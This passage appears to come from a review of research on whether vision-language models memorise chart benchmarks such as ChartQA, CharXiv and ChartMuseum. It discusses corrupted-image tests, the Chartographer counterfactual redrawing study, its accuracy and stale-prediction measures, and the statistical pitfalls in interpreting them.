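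| TinyChart | 83.6% | 77.9% | 57.5% | 28.5% | 71.4% |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9% | 48.3% | 38.0% | 24.9% | 50.8% |

The drops at the hard setting are not very informative, because most people could not read those charts either. The easy setting is a better test, and GPT-4o lost less than 3 points there, while ChartAssistant, a model specialised in charts, lost 32. ChartAssistant also lost 29 points when only the wording of the question changed, so seeing the chart was not its only difficulty. Narrow training on ChartQA-style questions could explain both losses. However, the human study used only one chart for each kind of damage, so the settings may be too severe for charts with smaller print.

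In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 100 new multiple-choice questions about charts from ChartQAPro. With intact charts, GPT-4o answered 70% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 88%. Severe Gaussian blur reduced these scores to 45%, 54% and 54%. Covering important text and marks, at most 7% of the image, lowered each model's score by 10 to 12 points. Covering less important areas lowered scores by 1 to 8 points.

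Some responses marked wrong in this test were sensible. In 25 of 100 cases of severe motion blur, Claude Sonnet 4's response was a request for a clearer image or a comment on the poor image quality. Shin and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it identified the one false statement about the chart, so reasonable refusals to answer got no credit. They also acknowledge that people could hardly read some of the damaged charts.

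The choice of damage also affects the result. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), a study of reasoning over text in images that includes chart questions, used a pilot with 100 questions and six models to select five of 18 kinds of damage. When the paper repeated the selection on random resamples of the pilot questions, it chose glass blur 86% of the time and defocus blur 29%, so a different pilot could have led to a somewhat different benchmark. The paper describes its set as a controlled diagnostic, not a full picture of real-world damage.

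A drop on damaged charts is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model that reads the chart will also fail when it can't make out the numbers. Shin and colleagues saw large drops even on questions they had just written, whose answers the models could not have memorised. Damage should have less effect on the score of a model that had memorised the answers, so high accuracy on unreadable charts would be more suspicious than a large drop.

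Moured and colleagues replaced the ChartQA images with black rectangles. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell to about 12%, and three other models scored between 11% and 16%. Some of the remaining correct answers came from background knowledge, such as that heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States. Others were lucky estimates. For example, one question asked for the missing number in the sequence 24, _, 32, 33, 42, and the 5% margin accepted guesses near the stored answer of 29. The low scores rule out widespread recall of answers from the questions alone, but not recall prompted by the image.

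Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a more specific sign of leakage when they gave models blank or unrelated charts. Models still gave the benchmark's answer to up to 21 of 100 questions in a category, and some of those answers were factually wrong. However, a model could have learned a wrong figure from the chart's original publisher, so these matches do not prove that the benchmark itself leaked.

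### What a fair edit requires

The edited items must be as hard as the originals. The best check is to have people answer both versions under the same conditions, ideally with several charts for each kind of edit. Models known not to have seen the benchmark can provide a second check. Steady scores from a strong model are not enough to show equal difficulty, because the edited items may still be too hard for a weaker model.

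Each edited item must also have a known correct answer that a reader can get from the chart. Covering the only label that identifies a bar may make the question unanswerable, so the original answer would no longer be a fair standard. If the data changes, someone must work out the new answer and check that it differs from the old one by more than the scoring margin. For example, if a bar changes from 50 to 52, a model that repeats the old answer will still be marked correct under the 5% rule.

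A control should go through the same process as the edited item, but without the edit being tested. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues redrew charts both with and without values, so they could separate the effect of missing values from the effect of redrawing. *Chartographer* (2026), which redraws charts from code, also includes reconstructions with the original data. The prompt and scoring rule should stay the same, and each edited item should be compared with its own original, not with a benchmark average.

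Finally, the test needs enough items. Suppose a model answers *n* items before and after an edit. It gets *b* items right before and wrong after, and *c* items wrong before and right after. The drop in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 15 of 100 answers change from right to wrong after the edits and 5 change from wrong to right, the score drops by 10 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points. The 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from 1 to 19 points. With a fifth of the answers changing, a test needs about 620 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 5 points, and more if many questions share the same chart, because their results are not independent.

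## What happens when the same chart is redrawn with new data?

Most of the hand-made edits changed a chart's appearance or its question, but not its data. Changing the data by hand is slow, because someone has to redraw the chart and work out the new answer. Jiang and colleagues automated both steps in *Chartographer*, published in May 2026. Their pipeline turns a benchmark chart into code, puts new numbers into the code and redraws the chart in the same design. The question stays the same, but the right answer often changes.

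### From one chart to twelve images

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is first given the original chart and writes a data object, which holds the categories, labels and values, and a Python function that draws a chart from that object. For the earlier population chart, the object would hold the countries and their populations, and the function would set the colours, fonts and layout.

An automatic check compared the resulting drawing with the original. If something important didn't match, the pipeline revised the code and checked again, for up to five rounds. Four of the researchers then reviewed the drawings. They first agreed on standards using a shared sample and then divided up the rest, so most charts had only one reviewer. They checked the marks, scales, labels and legends, and whether a reader could still answer the question. They accepted small differences in style and stepped in where the automatic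 repairs kept failing, for example on overlapping labels.

The pipeline kept 321 of 335 charts. It dropped two CharXiv plots that were too dense to recover and twelve ChartMuseum charts, most of which had unusual designs, such as energy-flow diagrams with many crossing paths.

For each question, GPT-5.2 also writes a program that generates new data. Jiang and colleagues run it with ten different random seeds to get ten counterfactual charts, which they call variants. The program has to change rankings, proportions or trends, not just add a little noise to each value. Another short program computes the correct answer from the chart's data. For the population question, it would look up Nigeria and Japan and return the country with the larger number. The question's wording changes only if the new data would otherwise make it unanswerable.

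The finished set has 440 questions: 150 from ChartQA's validation split, 148 from CharXiv's validation split and 142 from ChartMuseum's development split. Each comes with the original chart, a reconstruction that uses the original data, and ten variants. Jiang and colleagues tested nine proprietary models and six small open ones on all twelve versions of each question's chart, for a total of 79,200 answers. The models saw only the image and the question, and GPT-4.1 mini graded their answers.

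### How the study measures accuracy

For one model and *N* questions, let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly on the original chart and 0 if it doesn't. Let *r*ᵢ be the same for the reconstruction and *v*ᵢⱼ for variant *j*. Original, reconstruction and variant accuracy are then

$$\text{OA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} o_i, \qquad \text{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad \text{VA} = \frac{1}{10N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{10} v_{ij}$$

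Conditional variant accuracy counts variants only for the questions that the model got right on the original chart:

$$\text{CVA} = \frac{\sum_{i} o_i \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_{ij}}{10\sum_{i} o_i}$$

Suppose a model gets these results on four questions:

| Question | Original chart | Variants answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | 8 of 10 |
| B | right | 5 of 10 |
| C | wrong | 4 of 10 |
| D | wrong | 3 of 10 |

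The model's original accuracy is 50%. It gets 20 of the 40 variants right, so its variant accuracy is also 50%. But on the variants of questions A and B, which it had answered correctly, it gets only 13 of 20 right, a conditional variant accuracy of 65%. The two averages match because the model gains as much on C and D as it loses on A and B.

### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives averages over the models in each group. The original accuracies of the open models are approximate because they come from subtracting the proprietary models' correct answers from the total.

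| Benchmark | Proprietary, original | Proprietary, variants | Proprietary, conditional | Open, original | Open, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6% | 88.6% | 92.9% | 83% | 85.1% |
| CharXiv | 59.2% | 61.6% | 72.6% | 35% | 47.3% |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7% | 44.7% | 57.9% | 28% | 41.0% |

The models mostly keep their ChartQA scores on the new data. The proprietary models lost 3 points on average, and GPT-5.4 got 95.2% of the variants right when it had answered the original question correctly. Memorized answers therefore can't explain much of these models' high accuracy on the sampled questions. The result is good evidence that the models read new charts, but it only weakly supports the claim that they judge values from marks such as bars and lines. The variants keep the design of the originals, including any printed values, and a model can answer most ChartQA questions by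 reading those values.

The average score is most misleading on CharXiv, where it rose by 2.4 points for the proprietary models even though they failed about 27% of the variants of questions they had answered correctly. They more than made up for these losses by getting roughly 45% of the variants right for questions they had missed.

Part of the rise also comes from the redrawing itself. Averaged over all 15 models, accuracy on CharXiv was 49.6% on the originals and 54.0% on the reconstructions, which have the same data. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.1%, in relative terms, from the reconstructions to the variants, which have new data. The new data made the questions harder for the models, but the cleaner drawings hid the effect.

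ChartMuseum is the only one of the three benchmarks where the proprietary models' average score fell a lot, by 12 points. GPT-5.4 answered 100 of the 142 original questions correctly (70.4%) and 55.4% of the variants. It was right on 634 of the 1,000 variants (63.4%) of questions it had originally answered correctly, and on about 150 of the 420 variants (about 36%) of questions it had missed.

Conditional variant accuracy is a poor way to rank models, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. GPT-5.4's 63.4% on ChartMuseum is only 5 points above GPT-4.1 mini's 58.4%, but GPT-4.1 mini had solved just 75 of the originals, probably the easier ones. On all the variants, GPT-5.4 leads by about 11 points. The open models vary widely. Qwen3-VL-8B had nearly the same conditional accuracy as GPT-4.1 on all three benchmarks, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B got only 28% on CharXiv.

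### Text questions and visual questions

The models did best on the ChartMuseum variants when they could find the answer in printed text. ChartMuseum labels each question by whether it needs text, visual judgement, either one, or both (synthesis questions).

| Model or group | Text | Either | Synthesis | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary average | 78.7% | 62.0% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Open average | 48.2% | 46.4% | 41.3% | 33.1% |
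| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2% | 61.5% | 66.4% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 69.5% | 48.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 51.1% |

These accuracies count only questions that a model had first answered correctly. Even so, the proprietary models failed more than half of the variants of visual questions. In one text question, the answer depended on seat numbers printed next to party names. The right answer changed from 47 to 72, and every model answer that Jiang and colleagues show for the variant was correct. In a visual question from CharXiv, the models had to count the steps between two points on a staircase-shaped line. The right answer changed from 4 to 6, and GPT-5.4 answered 10.

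The text scores probably rest on few questions, about 17 of the 142 here if the share of primarily textual questions is the same as in ChartMuseum's test set (about 12%). The difference between text and visual scores is still large, and it agrees with the gap that Tang and colleagues found on unaltered charts. A model that is weak at judging marks will do badly on new visual questions whether or not it has memorised the old ones, so the low visual scores alone are not a sign of memorisation.

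### Why 100% is the wrong yardstick

Conditional variant accuracy can fall below 100% even if the models lost no ability, because some correct answers on the original charts come from luck rather than a dependable ability to answer the question. Counting only the questions that a model got right includes all of its lucky answers and none of its unlucky ones. A conditional variant accuracy of 51% therefore doesn't mean that the models lost 49% of what they could do. Jiang and colleagues encourage that reading when they note that the figure for CharXiv is well below 1.0 even though the average hardly changed.

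Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a model answers question *i* correctly on any one attempt. If the model tries every question twice and nothing changes between attempts, its expected accuracy on the second attempt, for questions it got right on the first, is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The share of first-attempt successes that a model repeats on a second attempt equals 1 only if the model always gets each question right or always gets it wrong. Suppose a model always answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and guesses among three options on the other 60. On the first attempt, it gets 60 right, including 20 by guessing. On the second, it gets the same 40 right but only about 7 of those 20, so it repeats its success on about 47 of 60, or 78%. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, because it also correctly guesses about 13 answers that it missed the first time.

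Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can be large. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured it in SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with and without added "skills". Adding skills appeared to lower success by 16.1 points in cases where the systems had succeeded at least 80% of the time without them. On held-out trials, which had played no part in choosing those cases, the loss was 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But luck didn't explain every loss. Cases chosen because the skills seemed to do harm lost an average of 56.2 points at first and still lost 9.9 points on the held-out trials.

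The reconstructions provide a better yardstick for *Chartographer*. They have the same data and the same right answers as the originals, so they indicate how often a model repeats a correct answer when only the drawing changes. The paper gives the counts for all 15 models together:

| Benchmark | Correct on original | Also correct on reconstruction | Conditional variant accuracy | Difference (points) |
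|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 1,985 | 1,894 (95.4%) | 89.8% | 5.6 |
| CharXiv | 1,102 | 910 (82.6%) | 62.5% | 20.1 |
| ChartMuseum | 959 | 744 (77.6%) | 51.2% | 26.4 |

On ChartMuseum, the models failed 22% of the questions they had just answered correctly when the data stayed the same, and 49% when the data changed. On all three benchmarks, the failure rate with unchanged data was a little under half the rate with new data.

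The two percentages in each row are not quite comparable. The reconstruction counts pool all the answers, so strong models count for more, while conditional variant accuracy gives every model equal weight. Weighting the proprietary and open groups by their numbers of correct originals raises the conditional accuracies to about 90%, 65% and 54%, which reduces the differences to roughly 5, 17 and 24 points. New data still clearly lowers accuracy on CharXiv and ChartMuseum.

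A yardstick below 100% is also consistent with tests that change only a chart's style. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew the same data in eight styles and asked three small open models the same question about each version. Depending on the model, at least one of the eight answers differed from the others on 59% to 73% of questions. Changing the plotting library had more than twice the effect of any other style factor. Jiang and colleagues' pipeline redraws every chart in Python, so part of the 22% loss on ChartMuseum probably comes from sensitivity to style and part from luck.

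*Compared to What?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to medical questions put to text models. It compares the effect of a deliberate change to the prompt with two baselines, repeating the question unchanged and paraphrasing it. Some effects were larger than the variation between repeated answers but no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. For charts, a reconstruction corresponds to the paraphrase, and repeated runs on the original chart would provide the other baseline.

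### What repeated runs add

Jiang and colleagues ran five of OpenAI's models two more times on ChartMuseum. In the first run, there were 321 cases in which a model got the original right and at least one of its ten variants wrong. In 216 of these (67%), the model got the original right in all three runs and failed at least one variant each time. They conclude that the questions a model fails in a given run depend partly on chance, but that the overall result is stable.

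Even the 67% may overstate how consistent the failures are, because a model can easily miss one variant out of ten. A model with a 90% chance of answering each variant correctly would miss at least one 65% of the time. GPT-5.4 missed at least one variant for 81 of the 100 originals it answered correctly in the first run. When a failure didn't recur, the model had either got the original wrong in a later run or got all ten variants right, and the first is more likely for a weak model. Only 25 of GPT-4o's 47 failures recurred, so many of its correct answers on the originals may have been lucky.

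The averages were more stable than the individual cases. Over three runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 69.0% on the originals and 55.8% on the variants, and all five models did worse on the variants in every run. This comparison covers all the questions, not just those a model first got right, so lucky answers don't bias it and it is the better evidence that the ChartMuseum variants are harder for these models.

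The repeated runs could also remove the effect of luck from the conditional measure. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this for text questions by choosing items with one set of trials and measuring the change on another. For charts, researchers could take the questions a model got right in the first run and compare its accuracy on the originals and the variants in the second. Questions the model first got right by luck would then lower both scores, and the remaining difference would come from the new charts.

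### Memory tied to the exact image

A model might recognise a test chart by its exact appearance and recall the answer. If models often did this, they should score lower on reconstructions, which have different fonts, line widths and other details. On ChartMuseum, they averaged 45.0% on the originals and 44.9% on the reconstructions. On ChartQA, the averages were 88.2% and 88.4%.

Individual answers were also balanced on ChartMuseum, where the models got 215 right only on the original chart and 213 right only on the reconstruction. Random variation would produce about equal numbers, while recall of the exact image would produce more answers that were right only on the original. On CharXiv, 192 answers were right only on the original and 289 only on the reconstruction. Chance could hide a true drop of about 2 points on ChartMuseum if the answers were independent, but all the models answered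 the same 142 questions, so the hidden drop could be somewhat larger.

Higher image quality in the redrawn charts could also hide a drop in accuracy. Many of the original charts are low-resolution images from the web, while the pipeline draws clean, high-resolution charts. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini was asked to find the point where two curves were closest. It answered about 440 megawatts on the original and gave the correct answer, 200, on the reconstruction, although the two charts look nearly identical to a person. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested the ChartMuseum reconstructions at 75% and 50% of their original width and height.

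Resolution matters much less when comparing reconstructions with variants, because the same code draws both. Accuracy on ChartMuseum fell from reconstructions to variants by an average of 17.1% of its starting value, almost the same as the 18.2% fall from the originals. On the variants, models correctly answered 52.8% of the questions they had got right on the reconstructions, compared with 51.2% of those they had got right on the originals. The fall on ChartMuseum therefore comes from the new data, not the redrawing.

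These results are evidence against memory that depends on the exact image, but not against memorisation in general. A reconstruction has the same question, title, labels and data as the original, so a model that had linked the answer to any of these could recall it just as well from the reconstruction.

### Who checked the charts and the grading

Jiang and colleagues audited all 98 ChartMuseum reconstructions and their 142 questions. Every chart differed slightly in style from the original, but none had a serious fault, and every question was still answerable. They judged 138 questions to be about as hard as before, two easier and two harder. The models' nearly equal scores on originals and reconstructions support that judgement, though Jiang and colleagues were assessing their own work.

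Grading errors are unlikely to explain the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini regraded all 25,560 ChartMuseum answers, and all three graders, including the original one, agreed on 97.2% of them. The average conditional variant accuracy ranged from 51.1% to 51.3% depending on the grader. A human check of a sample would still be useful, because language models can share mistakes and all three graders were also among the models tested.

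Comparing the models requires more caution. The Claude models and the open models could write at most 1,024 tokens per answer, while OpenAI's and Google's models used their providers' default settings. The prompt also asked for only a brief rationale. A model that needs a long series of steps to compare many marks might do better without those limits.

### Are the variants harder?

The audit covered the reconstructions but not the variants, and the paper reports no human score on the variants. This is a serious gap because new data can make a question harder even when its wording and the chart's design stay the same.

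In one example, models had to identify the month when the price index peaked on a line chart of metal prices. On the original chart the answer was May 2024, which was labeled on the axis. On one variant the peak moved to December 2024, which had no label, so the month had to be worked out from the labels for November and February. GPT-5.4 answered correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered November. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this variant is harder because it requires an extra inference.

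Random data can also put values close to the cutoff in a question. One CharXiv question asks how many bars exceed 0.25, and the correct answer changes from two to three when the chart is redrawn. Several bars in the example are close to 0.25, so a small error in judging their height changes the count. GPT-5.4 answered four and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered five.

The original questions may be unusually easy for their type because people wrote them after looking at the chart. ChartMuseum's question writers preferred comparisons with one clear outcome. A question about which line rises most makes sense when one line is obviously steepest, but when the chart is redrawn with random data, the two steepest lines may be almost equal. A model could then do worse on the variants even if it had never seen the original chart and used the same method on both.

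Something similar happened with ImageNet, a large benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Researchers built a new test set by following the original procedure, and models scored 11.7 points lower on it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) attributed an estimated 8.1 points of that drop to how the new images were selected. The new images were supposed to match the old ones in how often human annotators agreed that an image showed its label, but the match was less close than intended.

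Older models give a rough check on whether leaked questions caused the drop on ChartMuseum. GPT-4o's training data ended well before ChartMuseum came out. Its average score over three runs fell from 36.4% on the originals to 30.7% on the variants, a relative drop of 16%. GPT-5.4, which came out in 2026 and could have been trained on the benchmark, had a relative drop of 19%. With only 142 questions, the 3-point difference between these relative drops could easily be chance. GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the source charts, but probably not on the benchmark's questions and answers, so a drop of this size doesn't require leaked questions or answers.

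Researchers could run a stronger check with the existing variants, which no model could have seen in training. They could treat one of the ten variants as the original, select the questions that a model got right on it, and measure the model's accuracy on the other nine. If that accuracy were about the same as the model's ordinary conditional variant accuracy, there would be no sign that the model had an advantage on the original. A higher accuracy would mean that the original was either easier or more familiar, and human scores on the same charts would help to tell which.

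Variants can also be too easy to pass, because new data does not always change the right answer, especially when there are few possible answers. If the population chart were redrawn with random values, Nigeria would still have the taller bar about half the time, and a model that had memorised "Nigeria" would be right on those variants. Jiang and colleagues include such variants in the average. Conditional variant accuracy would be a better test of memorisation if it counted only the variants with new answers.

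### Later studies with regenerated charts

Later studies give researchers more control over how the answer changes. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) change the data in ways that have a known effect on the answer. For example, if they double every value in a chart, the answer to a question about one value should also double. They can then compare a model's two answers without needing to know the correct one.

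They also tested whether the changes made the charts harder for three small open models. Multiplying the values, swapping two labels or changing the axis range shifted accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Adding a constant raised accuracy by 3.8 to 8.4 points, and deleting the largest item raised it by 6.9 to 12.5 points. A change that seems neutral can therefore affect accuracy by almost as much as the average drop Jiang and colleagues found on ChartMuseum, though in the opposite direction.

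The kind of change also affects which errors it can reveal. Suppose a model answers α*a* + β when the true value is *a*. If every value is multiplied by *c*, or has δ added to it, the new answer will differ from the one expected from the model's first answer by

$$\beta(1-c) \quad \text{for multiplication}, \qquad \delta(\alpha-1) \quad \text{for addition}$$

A model that always reads values 10% too low has α = 0.9 and β = 0, so it passes the multiplication test and fails the addition test. A model that ignores the chart and gives a stored number has α = 0 and β equal to that number, so it fails both tests unless the number is zero. If the model's other errors are small, applying both changes to the same chart can help distinguish a proportional reading error from a fixed answer.

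In a pilot on ChartQA, Khanbayov and Kurban extracted the data from 218 test charts, replotted them and doubled the values. GPT-4o's two answers were inconsistent on about 48% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4's on 22%. These rates are much worse than Jiang and colleagues' results for ChartQA, where GPT-4o got 90.5% of the variants right after solving the original. But the pilot also counted questions that the models originally got wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy was only about 61%. Jiang and colleagues also copied each chart's design, whereas the pilot replotted the charts from the extracted data. If the pilot's plots had fewer printed values, that could explain much of the difference.

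Smaller and more regular changes would make it easier to compare difficulty. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models process bar charts internally, raises or lowers the target bar by exactly one tick on the vertical axis. A fixed-size change avoids the large differences between random variants, but it may be too small to alter the answer to a question about rankings.

In *LegendBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed the legend instead of the data. They generated 900 charts and several versions of each. Some versions changed only the legend's presentation, such as its position or the order of its entries, so the right answer stayed the same. Others changed which label belonged to which line or bar, so the model had to follow the new legend. The table gives overall accuracy and the share of cases in which a model gave the correct answer after each kind of change.

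| Model | Overall accuracy | Correct after change in presentation | Correct after change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.8% | 76.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.6% | 64.8% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.2% | 61.2% | 31.0% |

The change in presentation is a control, much like Jiang and colleagues' reconstructions. GPT-5.6-sol, which is newer than any OpenAI model in *Chartographer*, did about equally well after both kinds of change, so it had no particular difficulty following a new legend. GPT-4.1 mini did about 30 points worse when the meaning changed. Some of the versions with changed meanings also gave different items similar colours, which could make them harder to read.

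GPT-4.1 mini can't have memorised these charts, because Zhang and colleagues generated them after OpenAI released the model. Some of the underlying data came from ChartBench, which was already public, but the questions and legends were new. A model can therefore fail to follow a change in a chart even if it has never seen the original.

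## Does repeating the old answer on a changed chart show memorisation?

A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers may keep giving them after the charts change. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked whether each wrong answer to a redrawn chart repeated the model's answer to the original. On the two harder benchmarks, more than a fifth of the wrong answers did, which they consider consistent with possible memorisation. But a model may also repeat an answer because it misses the change, relies on background knowledge of the subject, or produces the same answer by chance.

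### Stale predictions and noisy updates

The measure covers only questions that a model answered correctly on the original chart. On each of the ten redrawn variants, the model can give the right answer (a correct update), repeat its original answer when that is now wrong (a stale prediction), or give a different wrong answer (a noisy update). If the population chart now shows Japan ahead of Nigeria, "Japan" is a correct update, "Nigeria" is a stale prediction, and "they are equal" is a noisy update.

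The rate of correct updates (CU) is the same as conditional variant accuracy. For the other two rates, *o*ᵢ and *v*ᵢⱼ again mark correct answers on the original chart and on variant *j*. Let *a*ᵢ and *a*ᵢⱼ be the answers themselves, and let *n* = 10 Σ*o*ᵢ be the number of variants that count. The rates of stale predictions and noisy updates are then

$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} o_i (1-v_{ij})\,\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=a_i], \qquad \text{NU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} o_i (1-v_{ij})\,\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}\neq a_i]$$

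The three rates add up to 1. The table gives averages over the nine proprietary and six open models.

| Benchmark | Models | Correct updates | Noisy updates | Stale predictions | Stale share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 7% |
| ChartQA | open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 16% |
| CharXiv | proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% | 22% |
| CharXiv | open | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% | 28% |
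| ChartMuseum | proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% | 22% |
| ChartMuseum | open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% | 27% |

The last column is the stale rate divided by the total error rate. For the proprietary models on ChartMuseum, that is 0.094 / 0.421, or 22%. Dividing by the error rate adjusts for the fact that a model that makes more errors has more chances to repeat the old answer. The proprietary models had a higher stale rate on ChartMuseum than on CharXiv, but the same share of their errors were stale, so they were no more likely to repeat the old answer when they made an error.

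Most of the errors were new wrong answers, which a stored copy of the old answer doesn't directly explain. The repeated old answers also cluster in particular questions. Jiang and colleagues chose 29 CharXiv questions as case studies, and new wrong answers were the main kind of error in 26 of them. One of the other three asks in which panel every bar of one type is shorter than its partner, and 48% of the proprietary models' responses to it repeated the old answer.

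### The "Time Wasters" chart

The main example of a stale prediction is a ChartMuseum chart with irregular coloured bands along an age axis, one for each activity in a person's life. Red bands are "Time Wasters", and the question is which of these lasts longest. On the original chart, the answer is "Watching TV". One variant changes the data so that a different activity lasts longest, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered "Watching TV".

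GPT-5.4 explained both answers in almost the same words, writing each time that watching TV covers the widest range of ages and lasts longer than video games or going to concerts. Jiang and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having memorised the original chart or its question and answer, though they don't rule out a visual error.

The other two models' explanations changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said TV watching starts at age 1 or 2 on the original chart and at 3 or 4 on the variant, and it mentioned concerts only for the variant. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the starting age from about 6 to about 4 and added that video games end at around 21. If the models were repeating a stored description, these details should have stayed the same, so both were probably reading the new chart, but badly.

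The models may also have misread the original chart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by four or five years on when TV watching starts in the same chart, so at least one of them was far off and still answered correctly. The bands have no marks at their ends, and Jiang and colleagues note that the changes are easy to miss because the variant has a similar overall shape.

"Watching TV" is also a sensible guess without the chart. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected leisure and sports activities*, Americans aged 15 and over watched 2.60 hours of TV a day in 2024, about half of their 5.07 hours of leisure and sports, and spent 0.37 hours playing games. A model that has learned this pattern could tend to choose TV for any chart about wasted time, even if it had never seen this one. Asking the question several times without the chart would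 show how often the model gives that answer.

### What the rationales add

To see whether the example was typical, Jiang and colleagues examined the rationales for every stale prediction that the same three models made on ChartMuseum and for an equal number of randomly chosen noisy updates, 504 cases in all. They used GPT-4.1 mini to score, from 0 to 100, how far each rationale reused specific claims about the chart from the same model's rationale for the original chart. They did not give GPT-4.1 mini the final answers or tell it which cases were stale.

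The researchers also measured overlap in wording with ROUGE-L. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them.

| Model | Stale predictions | Claim reuse, stale / noisy | Word overlap, stale / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 89.1 / 59.2 | 0.512 / 0.407 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 86.8 / 57.8 | 0.465 / 0.400 |
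| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 85.6 / 65.7 | 0.454 / 0.389 |

Rationales for stale predictions reused far more of the original claims than rationales for noisy updates did, as we would expect if the models had memorised the original charts. But part of this gap is built into the comparison. A rationale usually states its conclusion, so withholding the final answer doesn't hide it. Any argument for "Watching TV" has to claim that TV lasts longest, as the rationale for the original chart did. A noisy update ends in a different answer, so its rationale has to make at least one different claim. A model that had never seen the original chart and misread the variant would produce the same kind of gap.

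A fairer comparison would use variants on which the old answer is still right and the model repeats it. The rationales for these variants also lead to the old answer, so any extra reuse in the stale rationales would need another explanation. The most useful claims to count would be true of the original chart, false of the variant and unnecessary for the answer, such as the age at which video games begin. If a model often gave the original's values for such details, the shared answer would be unlikely to be the reason.

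The 504 cases also come from only 101 questions, so a few charts with many stale predictions could strongly affect the averages. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales can't separate memorisation from randomness, harder variants or visual mistakes.

### How often chance repeats an answer

When a question has few possible answers, a model will sometimes repeat the old answer by chance. If there are only two, as with Nigeria and Japan, the old answer is the only wrong one on the changed chart, so every error repeats it.

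Suppose instead that a chart has five categories and the model guesses among them at random. Suppose also that the new data is equally likely to make any of the five correct. The right answer then changes on four variants out of five, and the model picks the old answer one time in five, so 16% of its answers are stale predictions. It is wrong 80% of the time, so stale predictions make up 20% of its errors. For *k* categories, the share is

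$$\frac{\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{1}{k}}{1-\frac{1}{k}} = \frac{1}{k}$$

The proprietary models' stale share on ChartMuseum was 22%, about what guessing among four or five options would produce. Tang and colleagues required each question to have at least four possible answers, so chance alone could produce a share of up to 25%.

The real baseline could be lower or higher. Some answers are numbers or names from a long list, and a random guess would rarely match the old one. But models seldom guess evenly. A model may correctly rule out most categories and be left with two close candidates, the old answer and the new one. If it then chooses wrongly, it repeats the old answer, even though it used the chart to narrow the choice.

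The kind of answer therefore matters when judging a stale prediction. Repeating "blue" from a legend of four colours is weak evidence of memory, because a model could easily pick it by chance. Repeating 43.7 on a variant where the bar is nowhere near that height is hard to explain by chance. Jiang and colleagues report stale rates by model and benchmark but not by type of answer, so their averages mix both kinds of answer.

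### Missed changes and familiar facts

Models also give the expected answers about altered pictures they can't have seen before. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed small details of familiar things, such as by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count them. All five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were right every time on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers gave the usual count.

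The altered pictures were new, so the models had no stored answers to them and were relying on prior knowledge about chickens and logos. Masking the backgrounds cut the share of familiar answers to 35% and raised accuracy to 38%, so recognising the scene had evidently caused many of the errors.

In one task, Vo and colleagues used a pattern they had invented, so the models could not have learned it. They drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks grew steadily from the edges to the centre, then changed the contents of a single cell. The models got only 22% of the altered cells right, and in 56% of their errors they gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested. A model can therefore overlook a local change because everything around it looks regular.

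Redrawn charts can cause the same mistake, because a variant often has much the same overall shape as the original. A model that answers from a general impression of the chart will often repeat the old answer.

A model can miss a change even when its vision encoder has captured it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of models' vision encoders, and it counted the legs of altered animals with 95% accuracy. The encoders had captured the extra leg, and the researchers suggest that the language model's prior knowledge kept it out of the answer.

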